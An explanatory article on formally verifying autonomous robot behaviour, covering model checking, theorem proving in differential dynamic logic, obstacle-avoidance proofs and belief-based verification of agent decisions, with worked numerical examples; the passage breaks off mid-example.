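# Formal verification of autonomous robot behaviour and the limits of proving safety before deployment

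## What it means to prove something about a robot

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a model of a system meets a precise requirement. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and software, and researchers now also apply it to autonomous robots, which move through the world and choose their own actions. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and inspection machines in nuclear plants. A robot's wrong choice can hurt people, so manufacturers and regulators look for reasons to trust it before deployment. Specialists disagree about how far a proof can justify that trust.

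Engineers usually check a robot's behaviour by testing the real robot in chosen situations or by simulating it on a computer. Both methods cover only a sample of what the robot can do, and the sample may miss a serious failure. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, accept that testing is enough for many engineered products but not for autonomous robots, which depend on complicated decision-making software and increasingly work where failures are dangerous. A formal proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical model of the robot, including those nobody thought to test. It does not establish that the model represents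 the robot accurately, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

### Model, specification, assumptions

A verification needs a model, a specification and assumptions. The model is a mathematical description of the robot, its software and its surroundings. It always leaves things out, so a model of a delivery robot might include position and speed but not tyre wear. The specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a proof tool to check. "Drive carefully" is too vague, but "stay at least half a metre from every person" might work once someone has defined what counts as a person and where to measure from. The assumptions are conditions, such as working brakes, that must hold in the world for a result about the model to apply to the real robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, describes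 a common style of specification that includes the assumptions by stating what the system guarantees afterwards if certain conditions hold beforehand.

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never hits a wall", while a liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as "the robot reaches the charger". A useful robot needs both. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, point out that a robot that never moves is technically safe. One recorded collision refutes the safety property, but no finite recording can refute the liveness property, because the robot might still reach the charger after the recording stops.

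Temporal logic expresses statements about behaviour over time by adding symbols to ordinary logic, commonly G for "always" and F for "eventually". G(no collision) means that no collision happens now or at any later time. The symbols can be combined, so G(request → F delivery) means that every request is eventually followed by a delivery.

### A robot with six states

Model checking automatically searches every state a model can reach, looking for a violation of the specification. A state is a complete snapshot of the model at one moment. *Robot navigation*, a tutorial for the model checker PRISM, uses a robot model small enough to check by hand. The robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns, with cells 0, 1 and 2 along the top and 3, 4 and 5 along the bottom. Its state is the cell it stands in. It starts in cell 0, and cell 1 is a hazard. Its moves do not always succeed, so one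 command can have several outcomes.

| Cell | Command | Cells where the robot may end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | east | 1, or still 0 |
| 0 | south | 3, 4 or 1 |
| 1 (hazard) | east | 2 |
| 1 (hazard) | south | 4 or 2 |
| 2 | none (stuck) | 2 |
| 3 | none (stuck) | 3 |
| 4 | east | 5 |
| 4 | west | 3, or still 4 |
| 5 | north | 2, or still 5 |
| 5 | west | 4 |

To check the specification "the robot never enters cell 1", the tool starts from cell 0 and adds every cell that one command can lead to, which gives 1, 3 and 4. Cell 1 is among them, so the property is false, and the tool can print the run from cell 0 to cell 1 as a counterexample. Forbidding the eastward command, as an engineer who saw this run probably would, does not make the property true, because a robot heading south from cell 0 can also slip into cell 1, with a probability of 0.1 in the tutorial's figures.

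Now suppose that better wheels rule out the slip, and that the controller never goes east from cell 0. From 0 the search finds 3 and 4, from 4 it finds 5, from 5 it finds 2, and then nothing new. The robot can reach only cells 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and none of them is the hazard, so the model is proved safe for runs of any length. The method is to generate every reachable state and check each one, which Tripakis (2019) calls conceptually easy in the lecture slides *Verification, Reachability*. But the proof now assumes that the wheels don't slip. If the real ones do, the proof still holds for the model but no longer shows that the robot is safe.

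The liveness property "the robot eventually reaches cell 5" also fails on the same grid, even with the better wheels, because the robot may land in cell 3 and stay there forever.

Six states is a small number, and the count grows quickly as a model includes more of the world. In PRISM's *Grid World Robot*, a robot travels along two edges of a square grid while a janitor moves at random, and the robot occasionally signals its base station. The model has 20 states on a 2-by-2 grid, 1,904 on an 8-by-8 grid and about a million on a 64-by-64 grid. Each state combines the robot's position, the janitor's position and the status of the signal, so the possibilities multiply. Specialists call this state-space explosion. They usually limit it by searching an abstract model with much of the detail removed, although, as *Safe-ROS* (2025) explains, some model checkers explore the execution paths of the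 actual program.

### A robot on a line

A robot whose position can be any real number has infinitely many states, so no search can examine them one at a time. Theorem proving instead derives the specification from the model by logical steps that a computer checks. The main tool is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step of the model.

*Lecture 4 and 7*, course notes from the University of Washington, describes a robot on an infinite grid. It starts at the point (0, 5), and each step takes it either one square north or one square diagonally southeast. A short proof shows that none of its infinitely many possible runs enters a circle of radius 3 around the origin. A step north raises x + y by one, and a step southeast leaves x + y unchanged. The sum starts at 5, so it never drops below 5, while every point in the circle has a smaller sum.

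A more obvious candidate for the invariant, "the robot is outside the circle", does not work, even though it is true of every run. A robot at (0, −4) is outside the circle, but one step north puts it at (0, −3), on the edge of the danger zone. No run reaches (0, −4), but a proof that proceeds one step at a time cannot use that fact unless the invariant includes it. Proof tools help check invariants, but Bohrer and colleagues write that finding them takes human ingenuity.

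Their own simplest example is a robot that drives along a straight line towards a point where it must stop. The model is a hybrid system, which means that it combines step-by-step software decisions with continuous physical motion. Four quantities describe it:

- d, the distance left to the stopping point
- v, the current speed
- V, the top speed
- T, the longest time between two decisions

At each decision, the software may choose any speed v from 0 to V if the distance d is at least T times V. Otherwise it must choose 0. The next decision comes at most T seconds later, and until then the distance shrinks at the rate v, which gives the differential equation d′ = −v. This cycle can repeat any number of times.

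Let V be 2 m/s and T be 0.1 s. Then T times V is 0.2 m, the farthest the robot can travel before it has another chance to stop. The safety property is that d never falls below zero, and in the logic that Bohrer and colleagues use it looks like this:

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ T ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

"ctrl" stands for the decision and "plant" for the motion that follows it. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "in every state a run can lead to". The starting conditions are to the left of the arrow. The proof takes d ≥ 0 itself as the invariant and has three steps.

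1. The invariant holds at the start. The robot sets off from a place at or before the stopping point, so d ≥ 0.
2. The invariant implies the specification. In this case they are the same statement.
3. One cycle preserves the invariant. If the software chose speed 0, then d does not change. If it chose to drive, then d was at least 0.2 m, and in at most 0.1 s at no more than 2 m/s the robot covers at most 0.2 m. What remains is at least 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

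Step 3 starts from any state with d ≥ 0 and ends in another such state, so it can be repeated for every later cycle. It also covers every moment within a cycle, because a shorter drive uses up less distance. The same three steps work for all non-negative values of V and T if we replace the particular numbers with symbols.

A small mistake shows how proof differs from testing. Suppose a programmer types 0.19 m where the rule needs 0.20 m. At a steady 1.5 m/s the robot covers 0.15 m between decisions, so the mistake has no effect and a thousand test runs at that speed would all pass. At 2 m/s the robot overshoots by up to a centimetre whenever a decision falls between 0.19 and 0.20 m from the stopping point. With decisions every 0.1 s and random starting distances, that happens in about one run in twenty. The attempted proof fails at step 3, because 0.19 − 0.20 is negative.

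The correct rule is safe, but a robot that comes to rest 0.15 m short of the stopping point can never move again, because the only speed the rule allows it is 0. So the liveness property "the robot can always get to the stopping point" is false for this model. Bohrer and colleagues call the example a toy, and then prove both safety and liveness for a robot that steers and accelerates in two dimensions.

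### From the model to the machine

The safety proof is correct, but a real robot that followed the rule could still run past its stopping point, because the model assumes that speed drops to zero the instant the software chooses a speed of 0. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, more than the 0.2 m in the rule. One test at full speed would expose this problem, which checking the proof could not do.

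Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the two claims different names. An abstract guarantee is a property of the model. An operational guarantee is a property of the deployed system in its actual surroundings. Assumptions join them, in this formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The letter m stands for the model and x for the material engineers used to design it, such as calibration logs or training data. The real system is w, its operating conditions are e, and u is all four together. In words, if the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for this pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee G.

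For the robot on the line, Ĝ is the theorem that d never falls below zero, and G is the claim that this robot, on this floor, does not run past its stopping point. Although the model is simple, A contains many conditions. The robot must make decisions no more than 0.1 s apart, and its speed must never exceed 2 m/s. A command to stop must take effect at once. The measured distance must equal the true distance, and the stopping point must not move towards the robot.

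A theorem prover can settle only the part of the formula about Ĝ. Engineers must use measurement and judgement to decide whether A holds. If A is false, the proof implies nothing about the robot, which may still stop in time by luck. For this reason Li and colleagues, who collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, count only statements that evidence could show to be false, which excludes "the environment behaves reasonably". The list of assumptions must also be complete, which is harder to ensure, because a false assumption that nobody wrote down can void the guarantee even when an engineer has confirmed every assumption on the list.

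Engineers can sometimes make an assumption true, or nearly true. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) ran the straight-line model on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and 180 to 220 milliseconds between decisions, so it travelled at most 5.5 cm (T times V) from one decision to the next. The robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed. They built that margin into the sensed distance, so the model's assumption of an instant stop was close to accurate, and left roughly another 3 cm for errors in sensing and motion. This worked because the robot was slow relative to the strength of its brakes. A faster machine would need either much more room or a model that included braking.

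### Where the research effort goes

Azaiez and colleagues surveyed work on formal methods for autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024, keeping 181 papers out of 20,764 search results. Model checking appears in 130 of these, runtime verification (checking the robot's behaviour while it runs) in 24, and theorem proving in 18. Smaller groups of papers cover methods that generate a plan or a controller directly from the specification. The counts overlap because some papers combine approaches. Only 31 of the 181 deal with a learned component, meaning a part of the robot, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The number of such papers has been rising since 2018.

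In 117 of these papers, the robot is a system of separate states with transitions between them, like the robot on the six-cell grid. In 12, the model consists of differential equations, as it did for the robot on the line. This suggests that researchers have put far more work into what robots decide than into the physics of how they move, although the split is not clean, because a grid of cells can also represent motion.

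The proportions are rough. The search terms included "model checking", "theorem proving" and "runtime verification", and Azaiez and colleagues warn that this may have inflated all three relative to methods that were not search terms. They also could not search Springer Link directly, although Springer publishes many of the proceedings where verification research appears.

Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to prove and when. Some want to prove in advance that the robot's motion is safe, using a model that includes the physics. Others would verify its decisions, with certainty where they can and otherwise by calculating the probability of failure. A third group accepts that the main software will remain unproved and uses a small, verified program to supervise it at run time. Some engineers expect the argument for safety to rest mostly on evidence from tests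 and service in the field.

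## The view that a robot's motion can be proved safe in advance

A robot's software controls when it brakes, but where it stops also depends on its speed, its brakes and the floor. Researchers who want a proof before deployment argue that the proof must cover software and physics together, because each can look correct on its own while the robot is dangerous. A braking routine with no programming errors still causes a crash if it starts to brake 30 cm too late, and nobody can tell from the code alone when braking must start.

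Supporters of this view also argue that such a proof establishes more than any amount of test driving could, and that it can do so before the robot is built, when the design is still cheap to change. Engineers can then check much of the fit between model and machine by measuring one quantity at a time, because quantities such as braking strength and reaction time appear as symbols in the theorem.

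*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) shows how to prove in advance that a wheeled robot's motion among stationary and moving obstacles is safe.

### Programs that contain differential equations

Their proofs use differential dynamic logic, which is also the logic of the formula for the robot on a line. Programs in this logic combine ordinary instructions with differential equations.

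| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := 5 | set x to 5 |
| x := ∗ | set x to any number at all |
| ?Q | carry on if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α∗ | run α any number of times, or not at all |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time while Q stays true |

For example, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0 describes braking at strength b. The condition v ≥ 0 ends the motion when the robot comes to rest, since brakes do not push a robot backwards. Time passes only in the differential equations and decisions take no time, so a modeller who wants to include computing delay has to represent it as a period in which the robot keeps moving.

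The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, while ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. A run may stop at any moment while following a differential equation, so "every run" covers every instant of the motion. A robot that clips a wall halfway through a turn violates [α](no collision) even if it ends the turn in open space.

Several of the instructions are nondeterministic, which means they deliberately allow more than one outcome. A modeller who does not know what a pedestrian will do can write "any velocity up to 1.5 m/s", and the square brackets then mean that the robot must be safe for all of those velocities. Nondeterminism involves no probabilities, so a proof must cover unlikely moves as well as likely ones.

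Tests such as ?Q need care because they discard runs. If a model's tests discard every run, [α]P is true for any P, so proving it does not show that the robot is safe. The ground-robot model avoids this problem by putting no test before braking, so the robot may always brake.

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for most of their results, breaks a program into parts. It proves [α ∪ β]P by proving [α]P and [β]P separately. It proves [x := 1 + 1] x = 2 by substituting the value, which leaves 1 + 1 = 2. Loops need an invariant, and so do differential equations that have no convenient solution. Once no program remains, only statements about real numbers are left, and an algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide whether they are true.

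### The robot and the obstacle

The modelled robot drives forwards along circular arcs. It can come as close to a straight line as it likes by choosing an arc with a very large radius. Its motion follows these equations:

x′ = v·c, y′ = v·s, v′ = a, c′ = −ω·s, s′ = ω·c, ω′ = a/r

The robot is at the point (x, y) and moves at speed v, with acceleration a. The pair (c, s) is a vector of length 1 in the direction the robot is heading, ω is the rate at which it turns, and r is the radius of its arc. The model treats c and s as changing quantities with their own equations, where a textbook would use the cosine and sine of an angle, because no algorithm can decide arithmetic that includes those functions.

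At each decision, the robot may brake at full strength b, or stay where it is if it has already stopped. It may pick a new arc and accelerate at the maximum rate A only if the gap to the nearest obstacle passes a test. The next decision comes at most ε seconds later. The model sets the obstacle's position to an arbitrary point instead of searching for the nearest obstacle. A proof that works for an arbitrary obstacle also works for the nearest one.

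Mitsch and colleagues assume that a moving obstacle can travel in any direction at any speed up to a maximum V, and can reverse instantly, which no person or vehicle can do. They chose such an agile obstacle because a robot that is safe from it is also safe from anything slower or less agile. They also prove that the same gap is enough if the obstacle changes course any number of times between two of the robot's decisions.

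Static safety means the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. With moving obstacles, no controller can guarantee this, because a person can walk into a robot that has stopped. Passive safety therefore means no collision happens while the robot is moving. Mitsch and colleagues also prove stricter properties, which depend on who is to blame for a collision.

### How much room the robot needs

Suppose the robot has just decided to accelerate towards a stationary obstacle. In the worst case it cannot reconsider for ε seconds. In that time it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the gap that the test must demand:

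v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the distance the robot would need to stop if it braked at once. The second is the extra distance it needs because of the delay. It includes the factor A/b because the robot must also lose the speed it gained before it could react.

Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s. Between decisions it can travel 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 1.1025 m, so the gap must exceed 1.31 m.

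A moving obstacle can use the same time to approach. The robot comes to rest after ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds, and in that time the obstacle covers at most V times as many metres. The required gap becomes:

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

In the example, the robot needs 1.15 s to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.725 m in that time, so the gap must exceed 3.03 m, more than twice the gap needed for a wall.

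Both derivations assume that the robot drives in a straight line, but the theorem shows that the same gap is enough on every arc. To simplify the arithmetic, the test compares the gap with the separation along the x axis or the y axis, whichever is larger. An obstacle that lies diagonally from the robot may therefore have to be as much as 1.85 m away before the robot is allowed to accelerate, although 1.31 m would be enough.

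The delay term corrects an omission in the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method of obstacle avoidance from 1997. The algorithm accepts any speed from which the robot could stop in the distance available. That rule covers only the first term, which is 1.00 m in the stationary example. Mitsch and colleagues point out that it leaves out the reaction time, which adds the other 31 cm. A proof that a program implements the 1997 rule correctly would not have exposed the omission, because it is in the rule itself.

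### Why the gap is enough

The derivation covers one decision, and the theorem has to cover any number of them, so it needs an invariant. As with the circle on the grid, the safety property itself is too weak: a robot 10 cm from a wall at 2 m/s is not touching it but can no longer avoid it. For stationary obstacles, the proof uses the condition that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/(2b). For moving ones, it uses the condition that the distance exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b whenever the robot is in motion. Each of the robot's options preserves these conditions:

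- **Braking.** After t seconds the speed is v − bt, and the stopping distance has shrunk by vt − bt²/2. The robot has driven at most that far, so it still has room to stop. The term Vv/b has shrunk by Vt, which is the farthest the obstacle can have come.
- **Staying put.** A robot at rest does not approach a stationary obstacle, and passive safety asks nothing of it when an obstacle moves.
- **Accelerating.** The test has just confirmed a gap that covers up to ε seconds of acceleration and a full stop afterwards. When the next decision comes, the stopping distance is still there.

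The first of these arguments needs more work when the robot drives along an arc, because its position has no simple formula. Instead of solving the equations, the prover checks rates of change to show that the robot stays inside a square around its last position, with a half-side equal to the distance driven. For passive safety, the user supplied 12 lines of hints, and KeYmaera X filled in 51,956 steps in under five minutes.

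As in the straight-line proof, the parameters remain symbols, so one theorem covers both a warehouse cart with weak brakes and a fast robot with strong ones. It also covers a family of controllers, because the model defines which choices are permitted but not which one the software makes. A team can therefore replace its route planner or optimise for comfort without a new proof, provided that the new software makes only permitted choices. Mitsch and colleagues describe the result as a safety net under any control algorithm for robots that move in this way.

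Designers can also use the theorem to find the highest safe speed for a given clearance, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did by rearranging the formula in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, an earlier version of the paper. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s can safely pass an obstacle 1.25 m away, as in a corridor, at up to 1.48 m/s. In a doorway with 25 cm of clearance, the limit is 0.61 m/s. If the obstacle might move at 1 m/s, these limits fall to 0.77 and 0.12 m/s. A robot with stronger acceleration and brakes but a slower decision cycle cannot safely drive through the doorway at all if obstacles might move at 2 m/s.

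Much of this caution comes from assuming the worst case, and more precise models can remove some of it. The basic test assumes maximum acceleration even when the plan is to coast. A refined version uses the planned acceleration instead. In the main example, the robot then needs 2.85 m of clearance from the walking person to hold a steady 2 m/s, rather than 3.03 m.

### What the two distances rest on

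The figures of 1.31 m and 3.03 m are only as good as the values that went into them. The formulas show how far each error would shift the gap:

| What turns out differently | Stationary obstacle | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.31 m | 3.03 m |
| The brakes manage 1 m/s² instead of 2 | 2.41 m | 5.71 m |
| Decisions come 0.2 s apart instead of 0.1 | 1.63 m | 3.58 m |
| Acceleration reaches 2 m/s² instead of 1 | 1.42 m | 3.22 m |
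| The true speed is 2.1 m/s and the sensor reads 2.0 | 1.43 m | 3.23 m |
| The obstacle moves at 2 m/s instead of 1.5 | no change | 3.61 m |

Brakes matter most in this example. If a wet floor halves their grip, both distances nearly double, and a robot that still uses the 1.31 m figure will hit the wall.

Mitsch and colleagues prove separate theorems for bounded errors in measured position, in measured speed and in the strength of the motors and brakes. In each theorem, the gap the robot must keep from obstacles grows by a stated amount, so a position error of up to 10 cm, for instance, adds 10 cm. Engineers must still find a bound that holds in practice. If they take it from statistics, such as a top speed that nearly all pedestrians stay below, safety is guaranteed only with some probability.

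Other assumptions are not numbers that a larger value could correct:

- The sensors report every obstacle, including the point on it nearest to the robot. A glass door that the laser scanner misses is not in the model.
- Obstacles move continuously and do not appear from nowhere. To the sensors, a child who steps out from behind a shelf does appear from nowhere.
- The robot is a point on a flat plane. Engineers have to add its real outline to the obstacles.
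- The robot drives forwards along the arc it has chosen, without skidding sideways, and its acceleration stays constant from one decision to the next.
- It starts at rest and clear of obstacles, or in some other state that satisfies the invariant.
- The software evaluates the test correctly and brakes whenever it finds no permitted alternative. The theorem is about a model of the controller, and production code with rounded arithmetic is a different object.

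Because of the last item, Mitsch and colleagues generate runtime monitors from the same models. These monitors check an unverified controller's choices while the robot drives.

### Letting a computer enclose the motion

Reachability analysis requires less insight than devising the invariant v²/(2b) + Vv/b. In its set-based form, a tool starts with all the states the robot might be in, computes a region certain to contain every state it could occupy a moment later, and repeats this for each following time step. If no region overlaps an obstacle, no trajectory from any of those starting states hits one.

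Suppose a robot starts somewhere between 0 and 0.05 m along its path and moves at between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s. After one second it must be between 1.90 and 2.05 m along the path, so it cannot yet have reached a wall at 2.10 m. With no wall in the way, the range of possible positions after ten seconds would be 19 to 20.05 m, and the uncertainty would have grown from 5 cm to more than a metre. For motion in several dimensions, tools enclose the possible states in boxes or other simple shapes, which also contain states the robot can never reach. When such a shape touches an obstacle, the engineer does not know whether the robot could hit the obstacle or whether the enclosure is too loose.

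The method runs with little human help, but it lacks some advantages of a symbolic proof. It uses specific numerical values, so changing the robot's brakes requires a new computation. The result usually covers only a fixed period, unless the regions stop growing and the tool can show that nothing new will appear. Mitsch and colleagues observe that the tool SpaceEx focuses on systems with linear or piecewise linear equations, whereas a robot that steers follows nonlinear ones.

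Hamilton-Jacobi methods start from the collision and work backwards. For every state they compute a value W, the closest approach that results when the robot does its best to stay clear and the obstacle does its best to hit it. Where W is negative, the robot can no longer be sure of escaping. With f for the equations of motion, a for the robot's choice and w for the obstacle's, W satisfies

∂W/∂t + min(0, maxₐ min_w ∇W · f) = 0

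The robot's controls maximise the value, the obstacle's motion minimises it, and the outer "min" records the worst moment so far. For a robot heading straight for a wall at distance d, with speed v and braking deceleration b, the long-run value is W = d − v²/(2b). A robot that is 1.5 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s and able to brake at 2 m/s², can stop with half a metre to spare. At 0.8 m, W is −0.2, so a crash is certain.

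Few robots have a solution this simple, so a computer usually approximates W on a grid. This method finds the largest possible safe region without a human supplying an invariant, and that region is often less cautious than one made by hand. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities. At 100 points per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The values between the points are also approximations, so they prove safety only if someone bounds the error.

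A barrier function is a formula h over the states that is positive or zero in the safe region and negative in a collision. It can be used to prove safety without computing trajectories or grids. If the robot can always keep h from decreasing when it reaches zero, then a robot that starts in the safe region can stay there forever. For the robot and the wall, let h = d − v²/(2b). Its rate of change is h′ = −v − (v/b)·v′, and under full braking v′ = −b, so h′ = −v + v = 0. Full braking therefore keeps h from falling, which proves without simulation that a robot starting in the safe region can avoid the wall for any length of time.

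This h is the invariant from the ground-robot proof in another notation. The short calculation assumes that the brakes respond the instant h reaches zero. A robot that checks its surroundings only every 0.1 s also needs the extra 31 cm. For more complicated robots, engineers often use an optimiser to search for a suitable h among polynomials of limited size. If the search fails, a larger polynomial might still work. The optimiser usually calculates with rounded numbers, so someone should check its result exactly before calling it a proof.

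### What such proofs have found

In 2013, Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues analysed a control algorithm for a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The algorithm was meant to push back against the surgeon's hand so that the tool stayed out of protected regions. The team used an extension of differential dynamic logic that can make statements about any number of objects at once. According to KeYmaera's *Case Study*, a web page by the research group behind the prover, they proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general and described exactly what could go wrong. This is a stronger result than a failed attempt to prove safety, which may only mean that nobody has found the right invariant. They then used the logic to design a replacement, and a computer-checked proof shows that it is safe for all possible inputs. That proof covers only the modelled tool and boundaries, not errors in lining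 up the robot with the patient's skull.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system, ACAS X, advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes close. It looks up its advice in tables too large for anyone to read, which an optimiser produced from a probabilistic model of encounters. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out, for each kind of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it is certain to stay clear of the other aircraft. They proved these regions correct in differential dynamic logic, assuming that the pilot responds within a known delay and the other aircraft flies straight. They then compared the regions with the tables from a version of ACAS X under development.

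The comparison showed that the tables sometimes gave advice outside the regions proved safe. A mismatch did not always mean a collision, because the system can correct itself with new advice a moment later, and the researchers extended their proof to cover such sequences. They could check the optimiser's output against the proved regions without proving anything about how the optimiser worked. Engineers have since trained neural networks to replace similar tables, which makes the comparison harder.

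Proofs can also confirm designs, though sometimes only in part. A humanoid robot needs to estimate which way is up to detect that it is starting to fall. An accelerometer alone is not enough, because it measures the robot's own acceleration together with gravity, and a walking robot accelerates constantly. One published design combines the accelerometer with a gyroscope and a measurement of velocity. Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, checked the mathematics of that design in a general-purpose theorem prover.

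The estimator computes a rough tilt and then a refined one. If z₁ and z₂ are the errors in the two, they change as follows:

z₁′ = −α₁z₁, z₂′ = γ(z₂ − z₁)S²(e − z₂)

Here e is the true vertical, S turns a vector into a matrix, and α₁ and γ are positive constants that the designer picks. The proof uses the quantity ‖z₁‖²/(2α₁) + ‖z₂‖²/(2γ), which never increases, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. Affeldt and colleagues derive from this that the errors always settle at one of two points. At one, both errors are zero, and at the other, z₂ equals 2e, which means that the robot's estimate of "up" points straight down.

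The original designers argued on paper that almost every starting error leads to the correct estimate, and that engineers can make the estimate converge as fast as they like within suitable limits. Affeldt and colleagues leave computer-checked proofs of both claims to future work. So far they have proved that a small error stays small and that the estimate always settles, but not that it settles upside down from only a few starting errors. Their model also treats the sensor readings as exact. The groundwork for these proofs included showing that the equations have a solution for all future time, which textbooks tend to pass over quickly.

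The approach has also reached large driving software. Autoware is an open-source system for self-driving cars, and one of its components computes the steering and acceleration that keep the car on a planned path. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, first modelled this component fairly directly and found that the sines and cosines made its properties hard to prove. The solution was to adapt the waypoint model of Bohrer and colleagues, which describes the target as seen from the car:

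x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

The target is x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left, and k is the curvature of the car's path. The model permits any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions, rather than reproducing Autoware's control law. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a car that meets these conditions can reach the target and stays within set bounds on position and speed.

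The theorem does not prove that Autoware meets the conditions. Ishii checked them on recorded runs of a simple driving task in two simulators, using a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. The simulated car reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. These figures cover only those runs, so the evidence that the actual software matches the proved model comes from a sample, as in any test. The theorem also covers only path following and does not guarantee that the path is clear of other cars.

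## The view that the robot's decisions, not their effects, should be verified

A proof about motion usually leaves out the robot's reasoning. The ground-robot theorem, for example, treats the choice among permitted moves as arbitrary. This approach suits a robot whose main problem is braking in time, but it is less useful for one that must decide whether to give up a search, switch to a spare fuel line or leave a convoy. If the model treats such decisions as arbitrary, the proof may fail because of dangerous choices that the real software would never make.

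In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify a robot's decisions rather than their effects. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a robot together with the real world, which is continuous and unpredictable. A coarse model of the world may be far from reality, and a detailed one soon becomes too complicated to analyse. In both cases, the modeller's assumptions tend to be hidden deep in the model, where the people who rely on the result may never see them. The decision-making software, by contrast, is finite, so engineers can check it completely. Dennis and colleagues consider it most important to prove that the robot never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

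They argue that in many autonomous systems this software replaces a human pilot or operator, while the controllers underneath, which hold a course or a speed, are of a kind that engineers already know how to check. The new question is whether the software makes the decisions a competent operator would make with the same information.

### What the belief form says

An ordinary safety property has the form G ¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes" and the agent is the decision-making program. Liveness properties change in the same way, from F good to F B good.

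In the technical sense used here, an agent believes a statement if the statement is in its stored list of facts or follows from that list by the program's rules, even if it is false. A robot whose list contains "the way ahead is clear" can drive into a glass door without violating the belief form of the property. Engineers can check this form without modelling doors, floors or brakes, but the check does not directly establish anything about collisions.

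The position of the "not" in a property also matters. "The agent believes that nothing bad is happening" is a stronger requirement than "the agent does not believe that something bad is happening", which any robot with disconnected sensors satisfies. A stricter kind of property requires a positive belief before an action. For example, a car may accelerate only if it believes the gap ahead is safe, so a car with no information must not accelerate.

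### Beliefs, goals and plans

These properties make sense only for a program that keeps its beliefs in a readable form. The usual design is the belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies a library of plans. In Gwendolen, the language that Dennis and colleagues use, each plan has three parts:

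trigger : guard ← body

A plan's trigger is an event such as a new goal or belief. Its guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and its body is a list of things to do. For example, when an agent acquires the goal of joining a convoy, a plan might make it start to change lane if it believes that the leader has agreed.

The design dates from the 1980s and 1990s, but researchers still build robots this way. *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) describes a small maze robot that forms beliefs about junctions and open paths from its line sensors. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses the same design to decide when a robot should explain its actions and what it should explain.

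Sensors produce numbers and the agent reasons with statements, so another piece of software translates between them. On a satellite, it might turn a fuel pressure reading into the belief "thruster x is broken", which the agent uses instead of the reading itself.

### Checking the program that will run

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker that runs the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine. The virtual machine can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch, so AJPF can follow every possible run.

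The engineer first lists every perception the agent could receive, which is possible because the translation software can produce only certain beliefs. Each time the agent acts, a stand-in for the world sends it a random selection from the list, and AJPF explores every possible selection. Four yes-or-no perceptions give 16 combinations after one action and 256 sequences after two.

Some of these combinations look absurd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, which AJPF had to check in a study of cruise control. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this. A proof that covers every combination does not require a theory of how the world behaves, but it still depends on a complete list of perceptions, which they compiled by hand. It also assumes that perceptions change only when the agent acts, as though reasoning took no time.

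### A robot that searches for survivors

Their simplest example is a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented as a grid of three rows and three columns. A person lies in one of the nine squares, and the robot's sensor detects people only in the robot's own square. In plain words, the program has these rules:

- If you have no belief that a person is here, and another square is unchecked, record this square as empty and move to the unchecked one.
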